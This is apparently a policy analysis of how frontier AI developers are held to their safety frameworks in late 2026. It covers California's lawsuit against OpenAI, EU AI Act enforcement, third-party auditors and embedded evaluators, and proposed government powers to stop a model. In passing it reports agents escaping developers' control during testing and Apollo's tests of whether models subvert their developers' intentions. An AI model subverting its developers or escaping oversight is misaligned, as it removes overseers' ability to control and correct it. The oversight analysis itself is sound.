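When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it used older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 provides neither remedy but leaves him free to seek both under other laws.

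Part of the suit still rests on the idea that a company should keep its promises. The state alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing environments and constant oversight but did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards.

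The nuisance claim goes further because it does not depend on a broken promise. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office argues OpenAI's disregard for safety itself put the public at risk. If a court accepts this, a developer could lose even if it had fully followed its own framework. But a lawsuit is slow. Bonta filed this one about four months after the attack, having already served a subpoena in September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying it looked forward to providing information, but in the complaint Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling by supplying mostly published material and redacted messages.

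The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could bring a similar case nationally. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The most likely legal basis for a case is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. For more than two decades the FTC has brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could likewise argue that a developer deceived customers by publishing a safety commitment and then ignoring it.

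The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot after reading its maker's framework. It could also call the conduct unfair, which requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. A first offence usually leads to an order governing future conduct, with fines only if the company disobeys it. But such orders can be severe. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' photos.

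### The European Union's powers over a model

The European Union's AI Act also relies on frameworks that developers write, but it gives the European Commission power over the model as well. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the US state laws, poses systemic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it from theft.

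A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework, decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and proceeds with development, release or use only if the model meets that standard. If it does not, the developer must first reduce the risk, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way that it has done so.

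The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three articles matter most:

- **Article 92** lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, if the company's documents do not settle whether it complies or if there may be a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- **Article 93** lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also takes the model back from existing customers or disables it.
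- **Article 101** allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to breaches of the Act's duties, to refusals of information or access, and to a failure to carry out an Article 93 measure.

The Commission's "request" is effectively a demand, because the Commission can impose a very large fine on a company that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

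Even so, a developer in Europe does not need approval to release a model. A company that signed the code sends the AI Office a report before release, but does not have to wait for a reply. If the AI Office found a problem in the report, it would need to gather evidence and probably talk to the company before the Commission acted, and by then the model could have millions of users. A recall would also achieve little once people had downloaded the weights. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern supply to the market, so they would do little about a model that a company used only internally.

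As of mid-November 2026, the Commission appears not to have publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model, or fined a developer under Article 101. This is weak evidence about its willingness to do so, because it had held these powers for less than four months and can request information and hold early talks with companies in private.

### Changing the rule before breaking it

The main objection to this approach is that a developer about to break its rule can change the rule first. California's SB 53 does little to prevent this. A company that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March, and publish the new rule on 31 March. The law does not require anyone to approve the change, set a standard for the justification, or prohibit the new rule from being weaker.

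The Attorney General could argue against this manoeuvre on two grounds. SB 53 requires a company to publish the framework it complies with, so the state could claim that the old version remained in force until the new one appeared. The company must also publish, no later than the release, a summary of the steps it took under its framework, and it might be making a misleading statement if the summary implied that the old rule still applied. But a company can avoid both problems by publishing the change first, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its pledge to pause. The law allows open revisions of this kind.

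New York has copied the 30-day rule. Its new oversight office can write further rules on what developers must report or publish, so it might be able to demand earlier notice of a change. The act doesn't clearly let the office reject a weaker framework.

A European developer would find this harder. Companies that signed the code have agreed to keep their frameworks at least at the state of the art, to record how and why they change them, and to give the AI Office each update within five business days. More importantly, the Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risks. A company can delete a safeguard from its framework, but it must then persuade the Commission that the risk is still under control. This answers the objection mainly because Europe does not rely on the developer's own rule alone.

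In the United States, a developer may not need to amend its framework. OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by interpreting its framework, and if a court accepted that interpretation as only a clarification, the 30-day rule would not apply. A company can also choose which of its documents counts as the legal framework, and OpenAI did not choose the Preparedness Framework, which requires a halt at Critical. Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding in February but called the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July. California could reply that the Preparedness Framework still fits the law's definition of a frontier AI framework, which covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. No court appears to have ruled on this.

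This approach also gives developers an incentive to write vague rules, because they can now be fined for breaking a firm promise but probably not a vague one. The "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks predates California's penalties, which give lawyers a further reason to use it.

Johnston argued that because SB 53 lets a company pick its own plan and change it when necessary, breaking the plan is "especially embarrassing". That is a fair point about honesty, and the law may well help catch companies that break their own plans. But it offers much less protection against a company that openly adopts a weak rule and follows it.

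### The fine against the revenue

Suppose that a developer earns $20 billion a year, a level of annualised revenue that OpenAI passed in 2025. Its framework requires a six-week delay to build safeguards for a new model that would bring in a tenth of its revenue. The sales at stake are:

$20 billion × 6/52 × 0.10 ≈ $231 million

If the company releases the model anyway, the largest fines for a single violation compare as follows:

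| | Largest fine | Share of the $231 million |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.4 per cent |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.4 per cent |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 1.3 per cent |
| European Union | $600 million (3 per cent of turnover) | 260 per cent |

California's maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of this company's revenue. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so the Attorney General might count each broken commitment or false statement separately, but the fines would match the sales at stake only after 231 violations. This comparison overstates the company's gain, because revenue is not profit and some customers would wait six weeks. Even if the company lost only a tenth of those sales, the delay would cost it 23 times the maximum California fine.

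The maximum European fine is large enough to matter if the company expects to pay it. The expected fine exceeds the sales at stake only if the chance of a full fine is above about 38 per cent. The Commission also calculates the percentage from the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If this developer had earned $10 billion the year before, the maximum would fall to $300 million, and the chance of a full fine would have to be above about 77 per cent.

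## The view that an independent examiner should check or decide

A state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework only if somebody discovers the breach, and outsiders rarely see enough to do so. Supporters of independent examination want a qualified third party to look at the model, the safeguards and the decision to go ahead. Their first argument is that the developer has a conflict of interest. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold may lose months of sales, and in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and interpreted the result.

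A government has less of a stake in the answer, but it may not be able to check the model itself. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise but lacks access to the models, the newest testing methods and the developers' talent. Specialist evaluators have some of that knowledge. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they can also think of new ways to probe a model and measure its abilities more precisely.

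### From advice to a veto

People who call for independent examination may have very different powers in mind. An examiner can have one or more of four:

- Advising: the examiner tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to do.
- Publishing a finding: the examiner can tell the public, whether or not the company likes the result.
- Certifying compliance: the examiner formally states whether the company met a legal standard or followed its own framework.
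- Vetoing: the model cannot go ahead unless the examiner agrees.

In the hypothetical launch described earlier, a model broke into a simulated network once in ten attempts, two weeks before release. Only an examiner with a veto could have held the launch. An adviser could have urged the company to treat that result as crossing the threshold, but the company could have launched anyway. An examiner with the right to publish could have warned customers and the government before the 15th. A certifier who came once a year might have discovered that the largest customer had the unblocked version, but probably months too late.

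Certification does not always put more pressure on a company than publication does, because the certifier may report only to the company. The pressure depends on what the company needs the certificate for. If a law forbade releasing a model without one, the certifier could in effect veto the release.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The rest of the act closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts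 on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 315 belongs at the certifying level. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, so the public should learn something from each audit. An auditor could have settled part of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by checking which safeguards OpenAI had in place. But the auditor measures a company largely against its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

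An annual audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. An auditor who came every December would have reviewed OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra months after OpenAI made them.

Governor Newsom of California signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but not a fee that depends on the result. The bill explicitly does not require an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, still considered it premature for a state to create its own system for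 such organisations.

Under the second law, AB 1405, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law from 1 January 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the company within the previous 12 months. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

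California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to list anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, along with any material gaps in its access. That list would be valuable to outsiders, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company, which does not have to show it to anyone. Developers can also choose not to buy this form of certification.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

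On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law, which Khan reproduces and criticises clause by clause. The law would give the main testing job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

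The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Separately, large developers would hire private auditors every year to check compliance with their frameworks, and organisations certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters such as internal deployment and security.

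Under this plan, CAISI would have more power than an adviser because the public would learn its findings. But Khan argues that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one. A developer that disagreed with CAISI could still release the model and face bad publicity, or a lawsuit if the model later caused severe harm. Khan accepts this arrangement for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor later liability can undo.

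Khan is especially critical of the deadline because it would make the evaluation requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. If five developers submitted models at once and CAISI could finish only two evaluations in time, three models could be released without a completed evaluation. Developers would also have a reason to oppose a larger budget for CAISI, since slow evaluations would not hold up their releases past the deadline. She suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension would be a small change to the text and would remove the worst feature without giving CAISI a permanent veto.

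Under the private audits, the company would hire and pay its own auditor, and Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Khan therefore thinks the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

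OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, presumably including the Illinois audit requirement. She also worries that Congress could do this before CAISI has finished developing its tests, partly in collaboration with the companies it would be testing.

Khan credits OpenAI's design with avoiding a single government censor between a company and its customers. Anthropic accepted such a censor eight days later, when it proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment.

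### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that month.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is a voluntary one-page document with four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

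- internal controls on models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports

The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has an outside examiner assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A company whose controls were designed to do little could therefore pass easily. As written, the accord commits the companies only to take the examiner's advice, and they did not promise to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method.

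Anthropic has since gone further, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff members had moved into its offices. They have desks, company equipment and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR finds the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

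METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes the other two. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, is in the lowest tier, although biological weapons are among the dangers that thresholds most often cover.

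OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI gives each assessor the internal resources it considers necessary for that assessment. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

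Apollo will test four claims:

- that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions
- that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- that models have not attempted it during internal use
- that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

This work covers internal deployment. But none of the four claims is about whether a model has reached the High or Critical level, so Apollo could complete its assignment without checking any threshold determination.

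### Who hires the examiner

The table compares the terms as they stood in late November 2026. No embedded evaluator appears to have published a report from inside either company by then.

| | Strength | Who chooses and pays | What the examiner may see | Can it publish without permission? | Carried out so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Certifying | The developer hires the auditor | The act sets access requirements | The act requires some publication of results | Nothing; audits start in 2028 |
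| California (SB 813, AB 1405) | Certifying, if a company volunteers | The company | What the company agrees to show | The laws give no such right | Nothing; criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 |
| White House Accord | Advising | The company chooses; funding left open | No minimum | No such right | OpenAI cites the accord for its November agreements |
| METR at Anthropic | Publishing | Anthropic chose METR; its criteria exclude financial dependence | Nearly what risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged exchanges and model architecture | Yes, after limited redactions | Six people at work since October |
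| Apollo at OpenAI | Publishing | OpenAI chose Apollo and supplies computing power | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Yes, with redactions and limits on using what staff say | Agreement signed; two reports planned |

METR's terms best allow it to publish unwelcome findings, but it works at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation. SB 315 is the only scheme a developer cannot decline. Neither Californian law limits a company's freedom to dismiss an auditor, and no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to renew an evaluator's access after a critical report.

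Payment can create pressure even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the examiner may want to be hired again. Experiments in other industries have found that auditors report differently when the companies they inspect stop choosing and paying them. In September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

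Non-profits can avoid fees and still need the company's help. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The model METR used came from the same family as those involved in the attack.

### Too few examiners

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said they would receive as much material as employees do and spend most of their time keeping up with it. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the same arrangement the best news he had seen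 all week and hoped it would become standard.

Krell is right about a complete audit. Apollo's six people will have 24 person-months for four claims, or about six per claim. The pool of examiners is also small enough that METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a team of six could thoroughly examine one threshold determination if the company gave it the evidence in time, and the consequence depends on that determination. The shortage of examiners is a better reason to give them a narrow task than to do without them.

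### Access that the company can withdraw

More evaluators would not help if companies controlled what those evaluators could see and say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes the bargaining that followed the September promises. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to two people familiar with the talks, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company. OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve full reports.

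The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who works with several developers could carry their secrets to a rival, but those secrets can also be evidence of risk. Anthropic withholds the details of a model's architecture because of this worry, although it says it will generally try to share them when an assessment really requires it.

OpenAI's terms for interviews are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what was withheld.

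Employees must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, such fear could deprive an evaluator of evidence that no document contains.

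A legal right of access would help independent examiners more than better contracts would, because a developer could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. Even the UK government's AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to examine their models.

### False comfort

Even a thorough, independent examiner can miss a danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about a model outside the settings the testers used. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of autonomous agents. A favourable report could then reassure customers and officials more than the evidence justifies.

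An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much evidence a clean report provides. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's safeguards have one serious fault, which is equally likely to be in any of twelve areas. The examiner has time to check four areas, and has an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault if it is in one of them. The examiner never reports a fault that does not exist.

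- Chance of missing an existing fault: 1 − (4/12 × 0.8) ≈ 0.733
- Chance of a fault after a clean report: (0.2 × 0.733) / (0.2 × 0.733 + 0.8) ≈ 15.5 per cent

The clean report has lowered the risk only from 20 per cent to 15.5, whereas a report of a fault would, under these assumptions, make it certain that a fault exists. The contrast would be smaller with real examiners, who would look first where they expected trouble and would sometimes raise false alarms. Still, an examiner's warning usually deserves more weight than its approval, and a scheme can treat the two differently.

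Under an early version of California's SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified models. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Companies would have had equally strong reasons to seek an examination and to choose a lenient examiner. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

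## The view that a government should be able to stop a model

Auditors and embedded evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but no arrangement used so far lets them hold it back. Supporters of a government stop power want the government to have the legal authority to do that, so that somebody can act on such a report. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that private assessors could gradually take over the checking, but it wants the government always to keep the authority to act when those assessors fail.

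The argument rests largely on competition. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it reasoned that careless rivals would carry on. A law that binds every developer in a country solves that problem among domestic companies, because one that holds a model back no longer gives the others a chance to get ahead. Voluntary agreements are less reliable. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei welcomes initiatives such as the White House Accord but thinks that one company breaking its word would be enough to endanger the public.

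Amodei came to this view in stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and an early law might have required useless tests while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws first. Amodei thinks the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview ended the case for waiting. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He also thinks the most powerful systems may eventually need stricter rules, because they will look more like nuclear materials than aircraft.

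### Anthropic's version of aviation testing

Anthropic (2026) turned the comparison into draft rules in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it published with the essay. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would include a rich company that has not sold much yet, while the penalties in California and New York would not apply to it. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

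An independent evaluator would review the company's assessment, and a government agency would review the paperwork from both. The agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator had found that the company's deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

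The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

This is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. A new type of airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies it, but a model under these rules wouldn't need anyone's approval before release. The company would publish its test results when it released the model, and the evaluator would review the latest risk report, which might be months old. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public first, and the usual ban would apply to the company's next model. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that a government could begin with a lighter version.

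The framework also offers ways to limit the agency. One option, "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If an intelligence service learned that foreign hackers had got past a model's safeguards, the agency could act only if the company or its evaluator had already reported a significant risk, or if the agency found some fault in the reports or the evaluation. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, the head of safety found only that the company could not rule out a crossing. The agency probably could not have stopped that launch either, because that is not a finding of significant risk.

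Another option would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. If catastrophe were imminent, it could use a fast track or a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it. If the agency could impose remedies itself, the developer could challenge them through an expedited review. The choice determines which side a slow court hurts, because a model stays available while the agency sues but probably stays off the market while the developer appeals.

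### Two essays on one day

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Amodei's June proposals concerned deployment, but the new ones would also cover models that a company has not released. According to InfoCom, developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests. The law would also provide for embedded evaluators and allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its abilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match.

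The remaining principle would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. The delay would be automatic, so no official would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. (Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version voluntarily.) Lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as improving a future model, since that arguably includes asking the new model to fix a bug in the company's training software.

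Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that the testing would have "teeth". The major developers already test their models, so a legal duty to test changes little unless the law also specifies which results are grounds for stopping a model. thezvi also thinks a company determined to game a risk report could do so.

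Hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. Unlike Amodei, Altman and Brockman do not ask for a government to have the power to stop anyone. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI relies on agreement among developers, while Anthropic relies on law.

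OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes little computation and is hard to dispute within one company. But Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that it is difficult to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could make a model much better at planning a cyberattack without changing its perplexity, so a regulator could hardly base a ban on perplexity alone. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

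Other campaigners think both essays don't go far enough. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would remove the need to assess each new model's safeguards, but someone would still have to decide which models counted as superintelligent.

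### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The Trump administration considered a policy much closer to Amodei's position before settling on a voluntary scheme. The advocacy group Encode AI described press reports that an executive order might require government approval before a model's release. It also quoted the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who said models would be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

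President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures the cyber abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House, cybersecurity and defence officials.
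3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

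Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. People often misdescribe this as a required 30-day wait before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to an electricity company on 1 October, the government's access could start on 1 September at the earliest. The public release could follow on 2 October or months later, because the order sets no interval between partner access and public release.

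Another clause rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. A developer could therefore learn that its model was covered and release it the same day without breaking the order. A developer that disagreed with the designation could not appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

The process covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help an amateur make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Federal systems that held sensitive details about the most capable models would also be a new target for attackers.

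| | Anthropic's June framework | OpenAI's November essay | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Not stated | The NSA director sets the threshold; the developer decides on release |
| On what standard | A listed violation, such as a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Sufficient safeguards for each capability threshold | A classified level of cyber ability |
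| What they can stop | Further releases and, in extreme cases, use of released models | Progress past a threshold, if developers agree to the standard | Nothing |
| Appeal | Court proceedings or expedited judicial review | Not stated | None in the order |

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, said the administration had still not released it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which relies on such sharing.

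Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and an adversary could learn from it which abilities worry the NSA. Secrecy is harder to justify for the terms on which companies take part. The order calls for a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be classified.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, as does the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank where Conner has led technology policy. The center also warns against giving any president sole control over the industry. No developer needs permission, so the label is wrong on paper. But the clause disclaiming a licence applies only to section 3, and the order leaves the government's other legal powers intact. In June 2026 the government used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic suspend access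 to a model. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary process therefore has to consider how the government might respond if it declines.

If that threat is real, companies may treat a request as an order, but without the published standard or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide. But one use of export controls does not show that the government would punish a company for not taking part. Publishing the framework would at least let outsiders check whether it applies equally to all companies.

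### What Congress could add

Congress does not appear to have given any agency a general power to stop a model. In July, the Congressional Research Service cited two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency and security testing. The executive order lets companies decline testing. Mandatory testing would change that, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to act on a bad result.

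The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with clear limits on how it does so. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory independent evaluation of whether each frontier model is safe to release, and for any decision to block or release one to be temporary and reversible. An expiry date forces officials to look at the evidence again. Without one, a model could stay blocked merely because nobody wanted to take responsibility for releasing it.

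A licensing law would also have to survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment's free speech protections may partly cover a model's algorithms or outputs but do not rule out regulation. They also warn about administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers. In 2024, US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so Congress would be wise to spell out any power to stop a model.

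### Who would do the testing

Whoever has the power to stop a model needs enough skilled people to use it. OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (since renamed CAISSI), be the main tester. The executive order, signed the day OpenAI published that proposal, does not mention CAISI. It puts the NSA in charge of the determination and gives CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only a consulting role.

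The institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not cover every frontier developer. In late 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart jointly published some results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But such agreements do not guarantee that the public learns what the testers found, because publication depends on the parties' goodwill.

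The executive order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what funds would pay for the technical work, including the benchmark.

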